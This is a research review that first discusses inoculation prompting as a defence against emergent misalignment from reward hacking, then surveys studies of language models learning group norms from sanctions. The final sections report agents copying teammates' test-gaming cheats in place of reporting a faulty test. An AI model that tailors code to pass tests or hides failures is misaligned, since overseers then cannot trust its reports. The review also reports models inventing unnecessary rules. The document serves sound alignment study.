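If a reward doesn't show why it was given, developers could try stating a reason in the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to do this when the training signal is known to reward some bad behaviour. Developers ask for that behaviour in the prompt during training. They then remove the request when people use the model, as *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) explains. For example, they might tell a model to flatter the user while training it on flattering replies, in the hope that it won't flatter anyone who hasn't asked for it.

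MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested a similar idea in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Models that learned to hack rewards in Anthropic's training environments also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When the researchers told the models in the prompt that hacking was acceptable, the models still hacked but misbehaved much less in other situations. The same acts earned the same reward in both cases, but the models generalised differently because the prompt was different.

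A follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), repeated the work outside Anthropic's systems, with less clear results. A reader noticed that the prompt asking the model to hack had produced the most misalignment on average, apparently the opposite of Anthropic's result. The researchers replied that misalignment was too rare, and their estimates too uncertain, to say much about inoculation.

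*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) offers an explanation of how inoculation works. Training changes a model only as far as the behaviour it rewards differs from what the model would have done anyway. If q(y) is how often the training signal favours a reply *y*, and π₀(y | C) is how often the untrained model would give that reply in context C, the reward that training implies is, up to a constant:

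r(y) = β × log [q(y) ÷ π₀(y | C)]

Suppose a model flatters people in 10% of its replies, and the training signal would raise this to 80%. With an ordinary prompt, the pressure to flatter is β × log 8. If a prompt asking for flattery already makes the model flatter 80% of the time, the pressure is β × log 1, which is zero. If the prompt raises flattery only to 40%, a third of the pressure remains. When the prompt already produces flattery, training puts less pressure on the model to become more flattering in general.

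Statisticians call this explaining away, and Omar did it too when he put a punishment down to the punisher's character.

### Does the model get the message?

The forum post *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* favours a communicative interpretation and suggests that developers may be able to manage emergent misalignment by stating more clearly what the training is for. On this view, a model that cheats when asked to learns to do as it is told, while a model that cheats unasked learns that its trainers want it to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result fits this interpretation well and counts against any simple incentive account, on which the same reward for the same act should teach the same lesson.

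But the explanation in *Anatomy of Post-Training* requires only a prompt that makes the behaviour more likely, not an inference about what trainers want. Researchers do choose prompts that way. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), they generated ten rewordings of "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and kept the one that produced the most misalignment. That prompt gives no reason why anyone would reward a bad answer. The paper proposes using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, instead of prompts. If adapters can have the same effect, the model doesn't need a stated reason.

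Inoculation can also partly hide misbehaviour, which then returns when the context triggers it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports tests on models whose training data had led them to identify as Hitler. Models trained without inoculation gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. An inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters reduced this to 6%. Another, which asked for answers that a famous person of the last century might have given, reduced it to 2%, but the rate rose to 13% when researchers added certain prompts to the test.

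This does not by itself refute the communicative interpretation. An actor who learns to play a villain will be villainous again on stage without having misunderstood the director. The interpretation depends on whether a model responds to what a prompt means or just to its general resemblance to the training prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a method for narrowing these triggers by inoculating only the examples that show the unwanted trait and giving some of the clean examples a prompt that negates the inoculation. If models reliably took the original prompt as a message, developers should not have to train them not to flatter when a prompt tells them not to.

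Technical details that leave the message unchanged can also affect the result. *Shifting the Gradient* found that inoculation suppressed accompanying traits more strongly when the model trained on the words of the prompt as well as on the reply. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculating prompt contains an invented token whose meaning the model learns in an earlier stage of training. This might teach the model a new word, or just give it a convenient switch.

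Inoculation resembles communication, but the results so far don't show that models treat a reward as a message. They do show that what a model learns from a reward can depend on the context in which it gets the reward. A better test would train two models with prompts that make them cheat equally often, but give only one model an innocent reason for cheating, such as that the developers want to find holes in their tests. If the reason matters, that model should behave better than the other in other situations, whereas if only the probability of cheating matters, the two should behave the same.

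## Machines that learn a community's norms from its sanctions

A community sanctions whoever breaks its norms, so a newcomer mostly sees sanctions fall on other people, often without an explanation. This differs from a teacher training one robot by correcting what that robot does. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot starting work in a care home where nobody has written down where to walk without disturbing the residents or when someone may change the television channel. If a nurse frowns at a visitor, the robot has to work out what she is frowning at and whether the rule also applies to robots. Normative competence is the ability to work out from such reactions which norms a group enforces, and to act on those norms.

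If the robot is one of ten in the common room and all ten move roughly equally often, nine-tenths of the evidence about how to behave comes from the others. A robot that learned only from its own sanctions would waste that evidence and would have to break every rule to discover it. Sanctions on others are also a useful test of whether the robot treats sanctions as information, either about what is wrong or about what would bring a penalty. Because they don't penalize the robot itself, it can learn from them only in this way.

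### Silly rules

Much of the current research grew out of an interest in pointless norms. In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield used the term "silly rules" for norms that a group enforces even though breaking them does no material harm, and argued that such rules can be useful. Suppose a woman moving to a village wants to know whether people there would defend her against a thief. Thefts are rare, so she might wait years to find out. If the villagers scold anyone who wears a hat indoors, she can see within a day that they enforce their rules. Her inference that they would also act against a thief depends on the same people caring about both rules.

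In 2022, Raphael Köster and colleagues simulated agents that learned by trial and error to gather berries, including a poisonous kind with delayed effects. The agents avoided the poison better when others punished anyone who ate it. They did better still when the group also punished eating a harmless berry, because this silly rule gave them more practice at enforcement.

In 2023, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that learn what a group disapproves of from its public sanctions. Each agent has a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved, and trains it on every sanction in the group, whoever received it. The agent also has a built-in incentive to punish what the group would punish. The agents developed norms, which under some conditions left the whole group better off. But they treat every sanction as evidence of what the group disapproves of, so a few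 chance punishments early on could teach them all a rule that nobody chose. They also have no way to suspect, as Omar did, that the punisher was at fault.

### Sanctions as part of the context

Vinitsky's agents learned from sanctions, but they still acted to maximise a reward. Some of the same researchers have since proposed a theory of human behaviour that does not rely on rewards. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) extends the first version, which they published in 2024. On their theory, people decide what to do much as a language model continues a text. They use the situation and whatever they remember to answer the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?"

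A sanction is then information that other people add to the context and that changes which act is the likelier continuation. Suppose a visitor to the park is about to take a short cut across the lawn when she hears the keeper whistle at someone else who is crossing it. If c is her context and s is the whistle, the whistle is a sanction when:

p(cross | c) > p(go round | c), but p(cross | c, s) < p(go round | c, s)

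Here p is the probability that she continues with each act. Nothing in the formula measures how unpleasant the whistle is, and the keeper may have whistled at someone else. Leibo and colleagues give the example of telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The remark doesn't harm the prime minister, but it gives the friend a clearer idea of how prime ministers should behave. People even have to learn from their culture which gestures express approval and which express disapproval.

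The definition shares a drawback with the behaviourist definition of punishment, because it counts something as a sanction only if it works. If the visitor crosses the lawn anyway, the whistle was not a sanction for her, even though she may have understood that the keeper disapproved.

The theory's main rival is the view that people maximise rewards. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, and claim only that their theory explains the same facts more simply. The theory also differs from explicit Bayesian inference. The Bayesian learners that Cranefield and colleagues and Oldenburg and Tan designed have to start with a list of possible norms. A pattern completer doesn't, so it can pick up norms that nobody could put into words, such as how close to stand to someone. But it isn't guaranteed to weigh evidence correctly. If a group sanctions every violation of its norms,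 a Bayesian learner who knows this will give up a suspected norm as soon as one apparent violation goes unpunished, while a pattern completer will do so only if it has learned to in training.

The two accounts would agree about someone who predicted people's reactions extremely well, because she would have to consider everything that Bayes' rule takes into account. They disagree about worse predictors, which may include current language models. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms, and expect them to do so by observing sanctions. Because their theory treats people as if they had language models in their heads, researchers can test the conjecture on actual language models.

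### Fifty hidden norms

NormGym provides such a test in a simulated world of ten places, including a café and a library, each laid out on a grid. A newcomer has to do something there, such as order at the counter, and then leave. The other agents follow a hidden norm, except for at least one that does not know it. Any agent can break the norm, but a red cross then marks that agent for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points for a violation, twice what it gains for reaching a goal.

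All 50 norms are silly, so a model cannot rely on what it learned in training about good manners. Some restrict where agents may go, for example by forbidding the left door. Others govern when agents may move, how they queue or who sits where. For example, agents may move only on even-numbered turns, must queue in a zigzag, or must sit at the top left if they are in orange.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and keeps a written note of what it thinks the norm is. It then uses its final note to attempt new tasks, both in the café and in a place it has not seen. The shortest route always breaks the norm. Li and colleagues count a joint success when the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation.

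| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four small models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 88% | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was finding out what the norm was. Opus 5 did nearly as well in new places as in the café, which suggests it had learned rules and not just routes. Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of the café tests of queueing norms, compared with 21% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol was better at norms about sharing seats, doors and space.

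The human figure is based on the best attempt at each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, or about four attempts per norm. The researchers wanted to show that people can solve the tasks, and the figure does show that. Opus 5 is no longer the newest model in its series, so current systems may do better.

Li and colleagues also trained simple reward-maximising learners for a million steps, with a separate learner for each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one design reached all its goals in the café but broke the norm in most tests. Adding penalties raised its joint success only from 6.7% to 8.0%, and its rate of reaching goals fell to 10.7%. It spent more than half its steps standing still, perhaps because an agent that doesn't move avoids most penalties. It mostly learned to avoid acting, though a better reward maximiser might have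 found the permitted routes.

### Learning from other agents' mistakes

The stronger language models' beliefs about the norm improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then changed little, although the models kept breaking it. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents did something permitted. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. Over 56 steps, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without being sanctioned. Each one refuted the belief, but the model gave it up only after it was penalized itself. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or on both that and their own experience.

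These results suggest that the models respond mainly to sanctions they receive themselves, though the setup may exaggerate the difference. A model acts on what it believes, so a sanction for its own act usually means that its belief is wrong, whereas a sanction on another agent often confirms a rule the model already suspects. The prompt also seems to have described a model's own sanctions in words, while other agents' sanctions appeared only as red crosses in a picture. Neither point fully explains why 173 unpunished moves made no difference.

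The models also inferred rules that did not exist. Opus 5 often listed four or more rules for a single norm. Of all the rules it listed, 43% had no basis in the true norm and another 29% repeated its instructions. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added rules about an exit route and areas to avoid. Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian learner had the same problem, because an act that nobody performs could be either forbidden or just unpopular. In NormGym, unnecessary caution may add only a few steps, so a model can infer several false rules and still succeed.

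Li and colleagues tried to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to do better, using 33 of the norms for training and keeping 17 for testing. Training it to judge whether other agents' moves broke a norm raised its accuracy at this from 53% to 80%, but it still failed every test in the café. Adding practice at choosing permitted moves raised joint success from 0 to 13.7% (seven tests out of 51). The model still barely revised its beliefs after watching others, even though it had become much better at recognising violations.

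### When the only sanction is silence

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied a sanction that contains less information than a red cross. A newcomer, the small language model Gemma-3 4B, answers difficult exam questions alongside two other agents. They share reasoning that improves its answers, but only if its message follows a hidden norm, such as including a lightning symbol or writing "drendal" instead of "and". Otherwise, they reply only "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer begins by watching the others talk and gradually joins in.

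A newcomer that could look back at its last ten debates, but had no other help, got fewer than 30% of the answers right and rarely followed the norm. Stronger models such as Claude Sonnet also largely failed. However, the newcomer was not told about norms. It was told only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if other agents were unwilling to engage. The models may therefore have failed because they did not suspect there was a rule, not because they were unable to work it out. A person joining a group usually knows that it will have some norms.

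Wynn and colleagues added a second model that edited the newcomer's messages before they went out. They tried four kinds of editor. The simplest had instructions to make each message consistent with transcripts of earlier conversations. It followed the norm 61% of the time on average, more than any of the others, without stating a rule. The other three first wrote down a guess at the norm, and one of these compared messages that had received a proper reply with messages that had not.

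Editors built on Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69% of the time, compared with about 35% for those built on Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 nano. Some of the failures probably came from difficulty carrying out the norm rather than learning it. For example, editors rarely complied with norms that required a word to appear an exact number of times, which would be awkward to follow even for a model that had learned them.

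### Copying habits that nobody enforces

In a further experiment, members of the group had habits that nobody enforced, such as using a star symbol or the invented word "velmish". One editor correctly inferred that messages needed a lightning symbol, but also inferred that they needed a star, "velmish" and the word "side". Editors that followed the norm more often also copied more of these habits. Those designed to attend to sanctions copied them somewhat less.

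Copying everything makes sense for a newcomer who doesn't know which part matters, as long as copying has no downside. Wynn and colleagues therefore added one by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Earlier research by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues had found that preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models did not become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, both correct answers and compliance with the norm fell by more than half.

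The simplest editor was instructed to imitate the transcripts, so it was following its instructions when it copied the sonnets. The criticism applies more to the editor that compared successful and unsuccessful messages, because it was instructed to find the simplest rule that explained the difference.

GPT-5.6 Sol coped better in NormGym when Li and colleagues gave all the background agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. They tested eight norms on which the model had previously succeeded every time, and it still succeeded every time on six. It did worse on the other two, which both forbade a particular door. For one of them, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and giving way.

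The results might differ for several reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol is a stronger model than the editors in the debates, and Li and colleagues tested it only on norms it had already mastered. NormGym also prompts the model to state the norm and marks each violation as it happens, whereas "No response" applies to a whole message and could refer to anything in it.

The two experiments also measured copying differently. A newcomer in NormGym could count as fully successful if it obeyed the norm, even if it also paused pointlessly after every move, whereas Wynn and colleagues counted every message that copied a habit. The unnecessary rules in Opus 5's notes suggest that strong models can make the same mistake without failing the test. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as an editor in the debates would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

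### Communities that let things pass

In NormGym, every violation draws a sanction. Real communities let some violations pass, and language models may underestimate how often. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, collected 450 descriptions of people breaking norms and human judgments of how the violators and observers would react. Six language models predicted sanctions too often in cases where people expected observers to do nothing. The models' predictions matched human judgments less closely when the observer was socially more distant from the violator.

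A learner with this bias would treat silence as stronger evidence against a norm than it is. Suppose people object to 15% of violations, but a model thinks they object to half. It then sees five people do something it suspects violates a norm, and nobody objects. The odds that the norm exists should fall to about 44% of their former value (0.85 to the fifth power), but the model will cut them to about 3% (0.5 to the fifth power). It could conclude that a tolerant community has hardly any norms. Rai and colleagues tested predictions about written scenarios, so it is not yet clear whether models make this error when they have to learn a norm.

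### Cheating that spreads through a team

In the experiments described so far, the newcomer had to discover the norm. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that already knew the rule but saw others break it. The agents had to write programs, and each program had one faulty test that a correct program would fail. They were instructed not to tailor the code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Most of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

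When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier programs. The record marked each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed. Among agents that saw a cheating program marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest programs.

Other experiments with the same model varied what the agents saw:

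| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| Only a sentence saying that programs that pass the visible tests are accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no such sentence | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled "accepted" | 96% |
| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

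The labels clearly mattered, since agents were much more likely to copy an accepted cheat than any other. But disapproval had much less effect than one would expect if agents treated it as a message about the rule. The line about the audit reports an actual punishment, yet about two-thirds of agents still cheated, roughly as many as when the cheat had no label. The audit seems to have cancelled the encouragement that acceptance gave without doing much to discourage cheating. Fewer agents cheated after the AI reviewer's rejections, but 34% still did, far more than the 7% who cheated when they worked alone.

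An example of a cheat also shows how to cheat, which helps explain why cheats spread even when they are rejected. In the terms of Leibo and colleagues' theory, the record of a rejected cheat adds to the context both a precedent, which makes cheating more likely, and a sanction, which makes it less likely. The theory does not predict which effect will be stronger.

### Permission or a trick that works

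Vaid thinks agents took the "accepted" label as permission. Their written reasoning often cited the acceptance as a reason to copy. The internal state of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, provides some further evidence. On a scale from 0 (its state when working alone) to 1 (its state after being told that cheating was permitted), seeing an accepted cheat moved it to 0.49. But seeing the same cheat without a label moved it to 0.35, and the margins of error overlap.

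A program that checks only whether code passes the visible tests will accept a cheat whether or not the team forbids cheating, so by Bayes' rule its acceptance is no evidence about whether cheating is permitted. It shows only that the cheat works, much as the day-care parents may have learned from the fine only that being late cost little.

Some of the results fit this simpler explanation. One sentence about how acceptance worked made many agents cheat, although nobody had shown them an example of cheating or approved of it. In another experiment, no agents cheated when the record was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, from which they had learned that honest work would fail but not that anyone tolerated cheating.

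If the agents did take the label as permission, they treated sanctions as messages but misread them. Radkani and colleagues' participants learned less from a punishment when they doubted that the authority cared about justice. The agents would have needed similar caution about a checker that could not distinguish cheating programs from honest ones.

The agents responded better to disapproval that came with a reason. When an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in a warning on the team chat, the number who cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18. If the record had already labelled the cheat "accepted", 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

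Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This may not be true of Anthropic's models in general, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Whether cheating became a norm

Vaid suggests that acceptance by the checker gave the teams a norm. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) offer a way to judge such claims without knowing what goes on inside the agents. They ask whether the members of a group behave alike, whether the members' reactions to one another keep the pattern going, and whether similar groups could settle on different patterns. Animals that all drink at the only water source for miles have no norm of drinking there, because they would do so regardless of how the others reacted. Traders who compete to be fastest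 do affect one another, but they don't meet the third condition, because every market with the same rules ends up in the same race for speed.

In most of the experiments, an automatic check rather than a teammate decided which programs to accept, so the agents had little way to reward or punish one another. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see six neighbours' programs without any labels. Cheating still rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Since no agent in these networks was rewarding or punishing another, the cheating looks like copying rather than a norm that the group upheld.

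The cheating did not last either. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating persisted more among agents that worked through two problems in a single conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so agents passed on little of the tendency. By Anagnou and Salge's standard, stronger evidence of a norm would be teams that started alike but settled on different practices, with some members objecting to cheats and others objecting to teammates who reported the faulty test.
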